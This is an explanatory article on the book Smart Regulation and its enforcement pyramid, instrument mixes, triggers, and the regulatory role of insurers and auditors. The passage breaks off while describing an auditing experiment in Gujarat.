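# Smart Regulation by Gunningham, Grabosky and Sinclair, and its use for AI governance

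## What the book argued

*Smart Regulation: Designing Environmental Policy* (1998), by Neil Gunningham and Peter Grabosky with Darren Sinclair, argues that most environmental problems need a deliberately chosen combination of policy instruments, and that government need not apply all of them itself. An instrument here is a means of changing how firms behave, such as a binding standard, a tax, a duty to publish information or a rule of legal liability. A policy mix is the set of instruments and parties at work on one problem. The book uses "smart regulation" to mean the search for the smallest complementary mix that achieves the policy goal.

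When the book appeared, Gunningham directed the Australian Centre for Environmental Law in Canberra and Grabosky was director of research at the Australian Institute of Criminology. Gunningham and colleagues divided the chapters among themselves. Gunningham and Sinclair wrote the last one, which sets out the design principles, and an abridged version circulated separately as *Designing Smart Regulation*.

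### The problem in the 1990s

Environmental law traditionally relied on command and control, meaning binding government standards backed by penalties. These standards were dependable where inspectors enforced them, but they were rigid and often made firms spend more than necessary for a given improvement. Markets left to themselves did not protect the environment. In *Smart regulation*, a 2017 chapter that looks back on the book, Gunningham and Sinclair add that neoliberal governments had weakened once-powerful environmental agencies, and that businesses and campaign groups were filling the gap the state had left.

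The retreat was less uniform than that account suggests. According to figures in Ayres and Braithwaite's *Responsive Regulation* (1992), enforcement actions under the Clean Water Act in the United States had fallen by 1982 to 27 percent of their 1977 peak. A public backlash followed, and by 1984 enforcement was 30 percent above the 1977 level. The federal workplace safety agency lost much of its staff under President Reagan, yet it assessed fourteen penalties of more than $1 million in his second term, after none above $100,000 in his first. Agencies could still be tough, but they lacked the money and people to be tough everywhere. Gunningham and his co-authors took this constraint as given.

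Gunningham, Grabosky and Sinclair also complained that policy analysts tended to champion one instrument and treat the rest as rivals. Few had studied systematically how a tax, a standard and an industry code might affect one another when all three applied to the same firm.

### The enforcement pyramid

The book's approach to unwilling firms builds on *Responsive Regulation*, which Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite wrote to get past the dispute between supporters of strong state regulation and supporters of deregulation. They argued that firms, and the people inside them, have mixed motives, so an agency that always punishes antagonises managers who would have complied anyway, and one that only persuades invites others to exploit it.

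In the enforcement pyramid, a regulator begins with persuasion. If that fails, it escalates to a warning letter, then a civil fine, criminal prosecution, a plant shutdown or licence suspension, and finally permanent revocation of the licence. When the firm starts to cooperate, the regulator returns to milder measures. The pyramid is widest at the base because most cases should end there, since firms know that harsher penalties can follow.

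Intermediate sanctions matter as much as the most severe one. A broadcasting regulator whose only power is to take a television station off the air will hardly ever use it, and the stations know this, so very severe laws can produce very weak regulation. Graded sanctions also discourage delay. A firm that expects to bargain may gain by stalling even when compliance costs little, but it gains much less if each refusal brings a heavier penalty and more frequent inspections.

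This argument drew partly on Braithwaite's observations of coal mine and nursing home inspections, where staff would take a friendly inspector aside and point out hazards that head office had refused to pay to fix. Inspectors who arrived as stern law enforcers learned little. An agency that starts by cooperating can therefore gather evidence for a later punishment, provided it does sometimes punish.

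Ayres and Braithwaite drew a second pyramid for whole industries. It starts with self-regulation and moves up to "enforced self-regulation", in which each firm writes its own rules and government ratifies them, then enforces them if the firm does not. The next level is ordinary government rules with discretionary punishment, and the top level is government rules with automatic punishment.

Gunningham and Sinclair say Braithwaite's model covers only one instrument, state regulation, and they extend it to a three-sided instrument pyramid in which businesses and outsiders can also apply pressure. This understates the earlier work, because Ayres and Braithwaite had already suggested that a pyramid could rise from self-regulation through licensing to taxes on harm, and had given public interest groups a formal role in watching regulators. The 1998 book is more novel in its attention to commercial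 outsiders such as banks and insurers, and in its analysis of which instruments help or hinder one another.

Gunningham (2015) explains in *Compliance, Enforcement, and Regulatory Excellence* that step-by-step escalation suits firms that the regulator meets often, but works poorly for the thousands of small firms that an inspector may visit once or never. This was a practical reason for bringing in outsiders, since a customer or an industry association, for example, may deal with those firms all the time.

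### The instruments

The 2017 chapter sorts instruments into five categories. The 1998 book had a sixth heading, free market environmentalism, which the later list omits.

| Instrument | How it works | Example | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command and control | Government sets a binding standard and penalises breaches | A ban on making a highly toxic substance | Dependable, if government enforces it | Rigid, and often costly for the result |
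| Economic instruments | Government makes harm dearer or prevention cheaper, and firms choose their response | A pollution tax | Efficient, because firms with the cheapest remedies do the most | Uncertain result, because firms may prefer to pay |
| Self-regulation | An industry body sets rules for its members | Responsible Care, a chemical industry programme | Flexible, with rules that firms regard as their own | Little enforcement from outside |
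| Voluntarism | Individual firms undertake to improve, usually at government's invitation | The US 33/50 programme for cutting toxic releases | Takes willing firms beyond the legal minimum | Other firms can free-ride |
| Information | Government or others educate firms, or make their performance public | The US Toxic Release Inventory | Unintrusive, and usually cheap for what it achieves | Unreliable when used alone |

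Economic instruments include taxes, tradable permits, subsidies and legal liability, under which a firm must pay for the harm it causes. Liability belongs with taxes because a firm that expects to pay for an accident has a financial reason to prevent one. The last three instruments in the table work best where a firm's own interest is close to the public interest. The further apart those interests are, the less a regulator can rely on these three instruments alone.

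Command and control comes in three forms. A technology standard prescribes the equipment, such as a scrubber on a factory chimney. A performance standard prescribes the result, such as emissions of no more than 100 parts per million, and lets the firm decide how to achieve it. A process standard prescribes the procedures a firm must follow to identify and manage its hazards, such as an environmental management system. Regulators mostly use process standards for hazards that are hard to measure.

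A technology standard leaves a firm little room to do better, since the firm either installs the prescribed equipment or does not. A firm gets no reward for beating a performance standard. Process standards are hard to enforce from outside, because an inspector can far more easily confirm that a procedure exists than find out whether managers take it seriously.

### The five principles

Gunningham and Sinclair do not offer a formula that picks the right mix. Policymakers should first settle the goal, study the particular problem, list the available instruments and parties, and consult the public. They should then work through five principles, in this order:

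1. Prefer policy mixes to single instruments.
2. Prefer the least interventionist measure that works.
3. Escalate up the instrument pyramid as far as the goal requires.
4. Empower the parties best placed to act as surrogate regulators, that is, to set rules, check or sanction in place of government. They may be second parties (the regulated businesses and their associations) or third parties (outsiders such as insurers, banks, auditors and campaign groups).
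5. Widen the opportunities for win-win outcomes, which benefit both the environment and the firm.

The preference for mixes has exceptions. For example, a ban on a highly toxic substance may need no other instruments to support it. The principle also does not favour using every instrument at once, an error that *Smart Regulation* calls "smorgasbordism". Firms can handle only so many requirements, public money is limited, and some instruments interfere with one another.

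Smart Regulation divides intervention into prescription and coercion. Prescription is the extent to which outsiders decide the level, type and method of improvement. Coercion is the extent to which they put negative pressure on a firm to improve. A pollution tax is high on coercion, since the firm can hardly escape the price, but low on prescription, since the firm may pay the tax or cut its pollution by any method it likes. An industry code tends to be high on prescription and low on coercion, because it sets detailed duties but has little to enforce them. The book gives no rule for weighing the two components against each other, so two competent officials could disagree about whether the tax or the code is less interventionist.

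Smart Regulation gives mainly practical reasons for starting with less interventionist measures. Coercive measures need monitoring and policing, which take up staff time. Prescriptive measures keep firms from finding cheaper solutions. Both can provoke resentment, and "conscripts generally respond less favourably than volunteers". If a light measure works with most firms, inspectors can concentrate on the rest. These benefits depend on the measure working, which officials often cannot know beforehand. The third principle, escalation, is largely meant to deal with that uncertainty.

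### Win-win outcomes and the quarrel with Porter

The fifth principle addresses why most firms had done little more for the environment than the law required, even though by the 1990s many writers on business held that they could profit from doing so through lower costs, a better reputation and new markets. Gunningham and Sinclair give two explanations. Investors judge managers on short-term results, while environmental investments pay off later. Managers also have limited attention, so they overlook savings outside their core business. They give the example of energy use, where firms invested substantially in efficiency only if energy was a large part of their costs, and otherwise passed up improvements that would have paid for themselves.

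If a firm would gain from environmental improvements anyway, a government order seems excessive. *Smart Regulation* prefers lighter measures, such as demonstration projects, technical advice, better accounting of environmental costs, or a subsidy that lets a small firm hire a consultant to find savings.

*Smart Regulation* proposes a two-track system for firms willing to go well beyond the legal minimum. Firms on the "green track" commit to higher performance in return for more flexibility, lighter paperwork, lower licence fees or preference in government purchasing. Everyone else stays on the conventional track. Each firm works out how much it could profitably improve when it decides whether to apply, so government does not need to know this. A firm that joins the green track and then deliberately falls short should face harsher treatment than if it had never joined. Otherwise, firms could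 join for the benefits without trying to meet their commitments.

At some point, further environmental protection only costs a firm money. Government can then move up the pyramid until avoidance no longer pays, or it can try to shift the point at which protection stops being profitable. On the second option, Gunningham, Grabosky and Sinclair disagree with Michael Porter, the business scholar, who argued in 1991 that countries with strict environmental rules often lead in exporting the products those rules affect. Germany had perhaps the tightest rules on air pollution from fixed sources, and German companies led in patenting and exporting the equipment to control it. Britain's standards had lagged, and over a decade its ratio of exports to imports in environmental technology fell from 8:1 to 1:1. Porter favoured strict standards only if they set outcomes and left methods open.

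Gunningham and Sinclair accept that government should encourage environmental technology. But they call the empirical support for Porter's thesis "somewhat tenuous", and they deny that strict regulation is the only or the best way to get the benefit. They suggest that in the chemical industry, government could begin with a self-regulatory scheme, add outside audits and published results, and intervene more directly if the scheme did not meet its targets within a set period. Porter's strict standards would come last. The dispute is mostly about the order in which government should use these measures, and neither side settles it. Porter's national examples do not separate the effect of regulation from other differences between Germany and Britain, and the chemical scheme is a proposal without measured results.

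The book develops its case at length through two sectors, the chemical industry and agriculture. In agriculture, the concerns are loss of biodiversity and the use of pesticides and fertilisers. Large chemical companies are easy to find and already had an industry programme to build on, whereas farmers are numerous, dispersed and often hostile to regulators.

### The later career of the term

Governments soon adopted the term "smart regulation". Canada's External Advisory Committee on Smart Regulation (2004) described it as "both protecting and enabling", a way to safeguard citizens while making the economy more competitive and innovative. The main themes of its report are faster approvals, less duplication between departments, and closer alignment with American rules, though it also calls for an appropriate mix of instruments at the lowest cost and for cooperation among government, industry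 and citizens.

The European Commission's *Smart Regulation in the European Union* (2010) moved further from the book. It uses the term to mean managing legislation from drafting to revision, through impact assessments, reviews of existing laws, and a programme to cut administrative burdens by 25 percent by 2012. While the Commission was still consulting, the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC 2010) objected that shifting responsibilities or costs to others, or giving priority to lighter regulation, does not produce a better framework. This objection also applies to the original theory, which favours lighter measures and sharing the work with outsiders, though only where these achieve the goal.

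Some regulators followed the original work more closely. The Environment Agency for England and Wales drew on Gunningham and Sinclair's work when it commissioned case studies and staff guidance on combining instruments.

By 2017, Gunningham and Sinclair were openly disappointed with how policymakers had used smart regulation. They wrote that policymakers had taken the label as intellectual cover for all sorts of reform. Policymakers would not climb the enforcement pyramid for fear of offending business, they kept campaign groups at a distance for fear of losing control, and they picked tools from a "grab bag" without asking whether the tools fitted together. In Australia, officials diluted a smart regulation initiative until it emerged as "smart policy". This selective use makes the theory hard to judge from government practice, because a programme without escalation or third parties provides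 little evidence about a design that depends on both. Gunningham rated the research on smart regulation "supportive but not conclusive". In the 2017 chapter, he and Sinclair also concede that the framework may be part of the problem, because it allows so many combinations of instruments and parties that officials may be put off doing the research needed to choose well among them.

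## How instruments are combined and escalated

Officials need a way to rule out most of the many possible combinations of instruments, so *Regulatory pluralism* (Gunningham and Sinclair, 1999) sorts pairs of instruments into three groups. Complementary instruments achieve more together than apart, whatever the problem. Counterproductive instruments interfere with each other. The results of context-dependent pairs vary with the circumstances. Officials can then build a larger mix from pairs that work and leave out the counterproductive ones. This is only a starting point, because three instruments may interact in ways that no two of them do, and the paper does not classify larger mixes.

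### Voluntary programmes above a binding minimum

The main example of a complementary pair in *Smart Regulation* is a voluntary programme added to a binding performance standard. The standard sets a minimum for every firm, and the programme encourages willing firms to do better. Without the minimum, other firms could let their emissions rise and free-ride on the volunteers. The programme's targets have to exceed the legal minimum, because otherwise it duplicates the standard at best.

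Gunningham and Sinclair illustrate the pair with the US 33/50 programme. In 1991 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) asked companies to cut their releases and transfers of 17 toxic chemicals from 1988 levels by 33 percent by 1992 and by 50 percent by 1995. Existing limits on toxic releases stayed in force. The roughly 1,300 companies that joined had produced more than 60 percent of the 1988 emissions. *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick* (Vidovic and Khanna, 2011) describes the programme as having no penalties for staying out or dropping out, and no numerical target for each company. Participants got publicity, certificates and a chance to share technical information. By the EPA's count, emissions had halved by 1994, a year early.

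Gunningham and Sinclair concluded that the programme and the binding limits together had achieved more than either could have alone, and they repeated the claim in 2017. Early research offered limited support for this. Resources' *A Voluntary Approach to Environmental Regulation* examined which companies joined, and concluded only that the reductions "could be substantial". The EPA's figures are also weak evidence by themselves, because the baseline was three years older than the programme, so companies could count cuts they had made before the EPA invited them.

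Later evaluations disagree about whether the 33/50 programme reduced emissions. Vidovic and Khanna (2007), in *Can voluntary pollution prevention programs fulfill their promises*, attributed the fall in emissions between 1991 and 1995 to an independent trend, contradicting an earlier study that had credited the programme. Their 2011 study covered 2,034 plants belonging to 197 participating companies and found no link between whether a plant had made its own commitment and lower emissions. Bi and Khanna (2012), in *Reassessment of the Impact of the EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program*, also used plant-level data but found that participants' releases fell significantly faster. The choice of comparison group may explain part of the difference, since an earlier version of Bi and Khanna's work included plants whose parent companies had never joined.

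Any such comparison may mislead if the programme also changed what non-participants did. Zhou, Bi and Segerson (2020), in *Evaluating Voluntary Environmental Programs with Spillover Effects*, point out that knowledge of cleaner techniques can spread to non-participants, so the gap between the two groups would not measure the programme's full effect. *How Voluntary Environmental Programs Reduce Pollution*, which covers about 12,000 plants, provides some evidence that 33/50 participants adopted more measures to avoid creating pollution and more measures to recycle or treat it. After the programme ended, only the increase in recycling and treatment lasted, and the mix shifted towards treatment.

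Existing or expected law may also have led companies to volunteer. *Voluntary Pollution Reductions* (Innes and Sam, 2008) found signs that enforcement, possible boycotts and the prospect of regulation all motivated voluntary cuts. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Voluntary Programs* (2016), by the EPA economists Griffiths, Wheeler and Wolverton, found a similar pattern in Ohio, where the state invited 100 of its largest emitters to set voluntary targets. Air emissions fell significantly at the invited plants, whether or not they joined. The plants may have expected mandatory limits if emissions stayed high, although the invitation contained no such threat. These results fit the idea that voluntary programmes need binding law behind them, but they make it hard to tell how much the programmes themselves add.

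### Permits, fixed limits and local harm

Combining an economic instrument with a fixed limit for each firm is the leading example of a counterproductive pair, because the limit stops the firms that can cut pollution most cheaply from making most of the cuts.

In an invented example, two firms emit 100 tonnes each, and government wants to halve the total. Cutting a tonne costs the first firm $10 and the second $40. Government gives each firm 50 permits, each allowing one tonne of emissions, and lets them trade. The first firm can cut all 100 of its tonnes for $1,000 and sell its 50 permits to the second, which then cuts nothing. At $25 a permit, the second firm pays $1,250 instead of spending $2,000 to cut 50 tonnes itself. The first firm receives that $1,250 and spends $500 more than it would to cut 50 tonnes. The payment only moves money between the firms, so the reduction costs $1,000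 in total.

Now the government adds a rule that each firm must halve its own emissions. The first firm spends $500 and the second $2,000, so the total cost rises to $2,500 while emissions stay at 100 tonnes. The permits no longer serve any purpose, because each firm needs exactly the 50 it already has.

Gunningham and Sinclair make the same objection to requiring specific energy-efficiency technologies from firms that already pay a carbon tax. The objection is weaker there because a tax, unlike permits, does not fix the total amount of pollution, so a standard may add certainty that the tax lacks.

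They allow an exception for pollution with local effects. In the example, trading leaves the second firm's emissions at 100 tonnes. This does not matter for a greenhouse gas, which does the same harm wherever it comes from. But if the pollutant is a farm chemical that runs into a river, people downstream of the second firm gain nothing from the first firm's cuts. A minimum standard for the second firm may then be worth the extra $1,500, on grounds of effectiveness or fairness.

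For some pairs of instruments, whether to combine them depends on the context. Industry self-regulation and voluntary commitments by individual firms, for instance, overlap so much that there is no general reason for or against combining them. Sometimes two policies clash because a government has conflicting goals. Australia made voluntary agreements with industry to reduce greenhouse gases while it gave generous tax subsidies for diesel fuel. Gunningham and Sinclair would remove the subsidy first.

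The book warns against using every instrument at once, partly because each new instrument forms a pair with every one already in use. Five instruments make ten pairs, and ten make 45.

### The instrument pyramid

After choosing compatible instruments, policymakers must still decide how much pressure to apply and who should apply it. On the instrument pyramid, pressure can increase on any of the three faces (government, business or third parties) or move from one face to another. For instance, an industry association might start with advice and peer pressure, then refer a stubborn member to government.

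The main example is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a self-regulatory body that the US nuclear industry set up after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident. Gunningham and Sinclair rely on a detailed study by Joseph Rees. INPO used education, persuasion, peer pressure and shaming to improve safety at its members' plants, but these did not work on every member. After pressing one laggard for five years without success, INPO turned to the government regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which could threaten criminal penalties and close a plant.

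INPO and the NRC communicated closely, so pressure could rise in steps through a series of increasingly threatening letters. INPO was better placed to apply the mild measures, but only the NRC could apply the severe ones. Gunningham and Sinclair attribute INPO's success to the NRC, "the regulatory gorilla in the closet", and in their 2017 chapter they suggest that "co-regulation" may describe the scheme better than "self-regulation".

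INPO may be hard to copy because nuclear operators have an unusually strong interest in one another's safety. An accident at one plant can turn the public and the regulator against all of them, hence the title of Rees's book, *Hostages of Each Other*. The chemical industry set up Responsible Care after its own disaster, the gas leak at Bhopal, but Griffiths and colleagues cite two studies in which Responsible Care members improved no more than other firms, and may have done worse.

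Some instruments suit gradual escalation better than others. Government and industry bodies can adjust rules and penalties for a particular firm. A pollution tax applies equally to every firm it covers, however cooperative each has been, so regulators cannot use it to respond to one firm's behaviour.

The pyramid may also have gaps. Sometimes no available party has a severe sanction, so pressure can rise only to the middle. In other cases the middle is missing. For example, a bank that could be liable for a borrower's pollution has good reason to examine the firm and press for improvements before lending. After lending, its only sanction may be to foreclose, which is too drastic for most problems.

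Gunningham and Sinclair give government the job of filling these gaps, either by applying the missing pressure itself or, preferably, by helping someone else to do it. Insurers, for example, can provide intermediate pressure, but they may need government to make firms report their pollution. Even when others carry out much of the regulation, government still has to know what each party can do and notice when nobody is acting.

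### Sequencing, triggers and buffer zones

Escalation up the pyramid deals with individual firms that fail to respond. For cases where an instrument fails across a whole industry, Gunningham and Sinclair propose sequencing, in which government holds a stronger instrument in reserve and applies it only if the milder one fails. Sequencing can also make a counterproductive pair of instruments usable, because the two do not operate at the same time.

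A threat held in reserve is more convincing if officials have little discretion over whether to carry it out. Gunningham and Sinclair compare three schemes from the 1990s:

| Country | Voluntary scheme | Threat if it fails | Explicit? | Defined? | In legislation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Agreements to cut greenhouse gases | Legislated targets | No | No | No |
| New Zealand | Agreements to cut greenhouse gases | A carbon tax | Yes | Yes | No |
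| Australia | Industry scheme to phase out HCFCs | Tradable quotas | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Australia had already legislated a quota system that would take effect if industry missed its targets for reducing hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), chemicals used mainly in refrigeration that damage the ozone layer. A later government could repeal the system, but doing so would be politically damaging. The American and New Zealand threats depended on the administrations that made them, and industry could hope to outlast them.

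The Australian switch required at least a formal step by the Minister, although Gunningham and Sinclair describe it as automatic. Under the Australian Government's *Ozone Protection Amendment* (1995), the Minister would specify the 1 January on which the first quota period started.

A trigger is an agreed sign of failure, such as a missed target, that brings in the stronger instrument. Gunningham and Sinclair recommend several triggers, because any one source of information may fail. Government might use random inspections, independent auditors, whistleblowers, local residents and compulsory reports from firms.

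The trigger should operate before the harm becomes unacceptable. Gunningham and Sinclair call the margin between the two a buffer zone. Australia's quotas, for example, would take effect well before HCFC use reached the limit in the Montreal Protocol, the international treaty on ozone-depleting substances. The more important it is to avoid failure, the larger the buffer should be. It also has to allow for the time the stronger instrument takes to work. If emissions could grow by 10 tonnes a year and a new rule would take two years to take effect, the trigger should be at least 20 tonnes below the limit.

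Australia made substantial progress. The Australian Department of Agriculture's *Australia's imports and exports of ozone depleting chemicals* (2019) says the country reached the second-last step of its phase-out in 2016. From then until 2029, annual imports are limited to the equivalent of about 45 tonnes of HCFC-22, a common refrigerant, and in 2030 the limit falls to zero. These figures do not show how much the original threat contributed, because Australia also had treaty obligations.

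There is other evidence that threats can change behaviour. In *Conclusion*, the last chapter of a book on cross-border environmental harm, Van Erp, Faure and colleagues (2019) describe how the European Union's threat to adopt stricter liability rules for oil pollution prompted changes in the international system, including an additional compensation fund in 2003. The shipping industry had earlier set up its own compensation scheme, hoping to avoid strict liability. A series of very damaging spills then persuaded governments to agree on higher liability limits. In effect, the trigger was the kind of serious harm that a buffer zone is supposed to prevent.

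A milder instrument can also come first as a "circuit breaker", a temporary measure that makes a strict rule workable. South Australia wanted to ban the clearing of native vegetation, but landowners opposed the ban and the state could hardly enforce it. The state compensated owners who were refused a permit to clear, and withdrew the right to compensation once most of the opposition had faded. Gunningham and Sinclair admit that this violates the principle that polluters should pay.

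### When gradual escalation is a mistake

Gunningham and Sinclair reject step-by-step escalation where there is a serious risk of irreversible or catastrophic harm, because a species may be extinct, or a nuclear plant may have exploded, before the regulator finds out how much pressure was necessary. They also reject it where the regulator and the firm don't deal with each other repeatedly, as with small firms that inspectors rarely visit. A tougher first response may then be justified, particularly where the risk is high.

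For irreversible or catastrophic risks, they suggest a "horizontal" approach, in which government applies several instruments at once, including a binding minimum as a safety net. The 1998 version of this exception covers any serious risk of such harm, but the 2017 version refers to a serious risk of "imminent" irreversible loss or catastrophic damage. The later wording could be read to exclude a grave but distant danger.

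The exception fits awkwardly with the INPO case, since *Smart Regulation* uses nuclear power both as its best example of escalation and as its example of where escalation is too dangerous. Five years is a long time to wait for a laggard to improve a nuclear plant. The best defence of the example is that the NRC's rules applied throughout, so INPO was escalating from a binding minimum. If so, the case supports having government apply the essential safeguards from the start and leave escalation for improvements beyond them.

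The horizontal approach also needs some limit, or it becomes the indiscriminate use of every instrument, which the book warns against. Gunningham and Sinclair do not say how many instruments are enough, but their analysis of pairs of instruments at least helps officials avoid combinations that clash.

### Criticisms and the reply

Baldwin and Black (2008), in *Really responsive regulation*, accept that the three-sided pyramid is more flexible than the original, because another party can step in where the state lacks a suitable sanction. But they argue that it has most of the same problems with escalation. Firms may respond more to competition or to the culture of their industry than to a regulator. Harsh penalties can damage the relationship a regulator needs to return to persuasion. Agencies may also lack the evidence, legal powers or political support to escalate.

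They drew on about fifty interviews at Britain's environment department, which they studied in 2005. Responsibility for illegal waste dumping, for example, was divided among the department, local authorities and the police. A firm that deals with several regulators may not know whose warning matters. Smart regulation makes coordination harder still by adding industry bodies and outsiders with their own interests and information.

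Triggers are also of little use when violations are hard to detect. Fisheries inspectors could check only a small share of boats and landings, and auditors had found it impossible to determine how many violations went undetected. Triggers suit HCFCs better, since a few bulk importers are much easier to monitor than a fishing fleet.

Baldwin and Black also argue that escalating according to cooperation can be unfair. A regulator may be lenient with a cooperative firm that has caused great harm and severe with an uncooperative one that has caused little. They think concerns about consistency and accountability may be even more acute when several parties apply the pressure. They propose that regulators consider a firm's attitudes as well as its compliance, the institutions around it, how different instruments work, and whether the regulatory system itself is succeeding, and that regulators adjust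 when any of these change.

Van Erp and colleagues question whether anyone can design a policy mix in advance. The mixes in their book, for fisheries, forests, climate change and oil pollution, mostly developed piecemeal as governments, companies and campaigners reacted to one another. It was also hard to tell which part of a mix had made it effective. The evidence comes from international problems, where no single government is in charge, so it counts less against designing a mix within one country.

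Peter van Gossum, Bas Arts and Kris Verheyen (2010) proposed narrowing the almost unlimited choice of instrument mixes to those that are feasible in a particular setting, an idea Gunningham and Sinclair discuss in their 2017 chapter. Officials would consider the country's usual style of policymaking, harmful effects from neighbouring policies, how the policy field is organised, and which instruments need another institution's cooperation. This would spare them from studying combinations they could never introduce. It could also lead them to treat present political obstacles as permanent, although the proposal includes a role for learning as policies develop.

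Gunningham and Sinclair welcomed this as a "constructive and nuanced" way to keep the essence of smart regulation and extend its practical reach. They agreed that a shorter list of combinations, suited to particular institutions, would help officials. Sequencing already partly meets the demand that regulators respond to results, since a missed target brings in a stronger instrument. But it assumes that failure calls for more pressure, when the original mix of instruments may have been wrong. The 2017 chapter mentions Baldwin and Black's criticisms only briefly and does not answer their concerns about fairness and accountability.

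## How insurers, auditors and campaign groups act as regulators

The instrument pyramid depends on pressure from businesses and outsiders. Gunningham and Sinclair give four reasons for recruiting them. Outsiders may have more leverage, since a bank that threatens to call in a loan can worry a firm short of cash more than any government penalty. They may also have more legitimacy, because farmers will cut their use of chemicals more readily for commercial reasons than on government orders. Third, public money is scarce, so government should save its inspectors for problems that nobody else can handle. Fourth, some industries contain so many small firms that government cannot identify them all.

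Gunningham and Sinclair also warn that outsiders seldom start regulating unprompted. Outsiders do so only where their own interests largely match the public's. A bank, for example, has little reason to stop a farmer from clearing native vegetation, because extra crops or livestock help the farmer repay the loan.

### Three conditions

The book gives no test for when a surrogate regulator will work, but its examples suggest that one needs information about how the firm behaves, an interest in better behaviour, and a sanction the firm fears. The farmer's bank has a sanction but no interest in using it. An insurer has an interest, because it pays for accidents, but it often knows little beyond what its client must disclose.

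Government can often supply the missing condition:

| Outsider | Interest | Sanction | What government can add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | Repayment of the loan | Refusing or recalling a loan | Liability for harm that borrowers cause |
| Insurer | Fewer claims | Higher premiums or loss of cover | Compulsory insurance, and compulsory pollution reports |
| Campaign group | Its cause | Bad publicity, boycotts or lawsuits | Funding, right-to-know laws, and legal standing (the right to bring a case) |
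| Large customer | Usually little | Taking its orders elsewhere | Lighter regulation for customers that make suppliers manage their hazards |

These measures also take public effort to check the pollution reports and catch uninsured firms, so surrogates save government less than one might estimate by counting inspectors alone.

### Insurers and moral hazard

In Gunningham and Sinclair's account, insurers can raise the pressure on a firm in steps. An insurer can visit the site or hire an independent auditor, then change the premium, and finally withdraw cover. It can also report a stubborn client to government, but whether it does this or just cancels the policy may depend on how competitive the insurance market is. An insurer known for reporting its clients would presumably find policies harder to sell.

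The standard objection is that insurance makes firms less careful because someone else bears the loss, a problem economists call moral hazard. Suppose a firm has a 1 percent chance each year of an accident that would cost it $10 million, and a safety measure costing $40,000 a year would halve that chance. The measure would reduce accident losses by an average of $50,000 a year, so an uninsured firm that could pay for the accident would buy the measure. With full insurance at a fixed premium, the firm would save nothing by buying it.

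Insurers have two main remedies. One is a deductible, the part of each loss that the policyholder pays. In the example, the deductible would have to be at least $8 million for the measure to pay for itself, which would leave the firm with very little insurance. The other is to cut the premium by up to $50,000 for firms that adopt the measure. This works even with full cover, but the insurer must be able to confirm that the firm has adopted and maintains the measure.

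In *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012), Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argue that insurers regulate their clients well enough to replace or improve on some government regulation. Competition pushes insurers to find cheap precautions, because an insurer that finds one can charge less and win customers. Insurers also hold large amounts of accident data, and they lose money if they misjudge a risk, whereas an agency does not. In the condensed version published by the Cato Institute, they describe pollution insurers that send engineers to see how landfills are built, and environmental insurers that hold clients to stricter private codes than the law requires. They compare premiums to a tax on risk, because each firm can buy the precaution or pay the higher premium.

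The law also affects which insurer has a reason to act. If manufacturers were not liable for injuries from their products, victims' health insurers would pay, but health insurers rarely know which products their customers buy. When manufacturers are liable, their insurers examine product designs, quality control and suppliers. A liability rule can therefore give the insurer best able to get this information a reason to improve safety.

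Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz replied in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022) that most of these practices only reduce the extra risk that insurance itself creates. In the example, the firm gets a premium discount for buying a measure it would have bought without insurance, so accidents are no rarer than if it had never been insured. Abraham and Schwarcz argue that insurers face serious obstacles to reducing risk below that level, and that lawmakers who want insurance to solve problems such as gun violence and cyberattacks expect too much of it.

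*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) addresses the dispute by setting out when insurance reduces harm. Insurance has a "net regulatory effect" if insurers' efforts to prevent losses outweigh the moral hazard that their cover creates. This requires that firms were taking too little care before they bought insurance. One common reason is that a firm cannot pay for all the harm it might cause. If the firm in the example had only $2 million in assets, it could not lose more than that, so the safety measure would save it an average of only $10,000 a year and it would not spend the $40,000. If government made it insure the full $10 million, a $50,000 discount would lead it to adopt the measure, and insurance would reduce accidents below the uninsured level. Insurance could also do this if managers were overconfident or did not know that the measure existed.

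Some evidence supports Ben-Shahar and Logue, who report that workplace injury insurance, with premiums based on each employer's record, has improved safety, especially at larger firms. But the critics also have examples. Trout notes that insurers have underpriced risks to win market share, and that some have encouraged clients to tick boxes or hide information to avoid liability. Some insurers of small American towns cover police misconduct with no deductible, so the town shares none of the loss. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Private Insurers Regulate Public Police* (2016) suggests that regulators could require a deductible.

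Insurers' interest in safety may also be weaker in the long run. *The Dark Side of Insurance* argues that a single insurer gains when its clients become safer, but insurers as a group depend on the world staying risky enough for people to need insurance. Ben-Shahar and Logue's competition argument partly answers this, since an insurer that ignores a cheap precaution risks losing clients to rivals that offer discounts for it.

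Trout expects insurance to do the most good for catastrophic accidents that harm outsiders, because customers do not punish companies for those risks as they do for unsafe products. He thinks a specialised insurer, preferably owned by its policyholders, would be more effective than a crowded general market. This is a theoretical prediction backed by case studies, and Trout works for a company that insures AI risks. He does not expect such an insurer to appear without a carefully designed legal requirement, which fits the book's view that insurers need government help.

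### Who pays the auditor

Insurers, banks and regulators can use an outside auditor's findings, but the firm under audit usually chooses and pays the auditor. An auditor who reports bad news may lose the client. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested whether changing this arrangement would produce more honest reports and less pollution.

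They worked with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, where a court had introduced yearly audits of highly polluting plants in 1996. Auditors could lose their certification for false reports, and no audit firm could audit a plant for more than three years in a row. But many auditors were probably not taking all the required measurements, since these cost about 40,000 rupees at a typical textile plant and plants paid an average of about 24,000 for an audit.

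The experiment covered 473 plants in 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly assigned 233 of them to a reformed system and left the other 240 under the ordinary one.

| | Ordinary system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant, about 24,000 rupees on average | A central fund, at a flat 45,000 rupees in the first year |
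| Rechecks | A sample late in the second year, without warning the auditors | A random 20 percent of readings throughout, with auditors told of the risk |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, pay of 35,000 to 52,500 rupees depending on accuracy |

Engineering colleges carried out the rechecks, measuring the same pollutants at the same places, usually within a couple of weeks of the auditor's visit.

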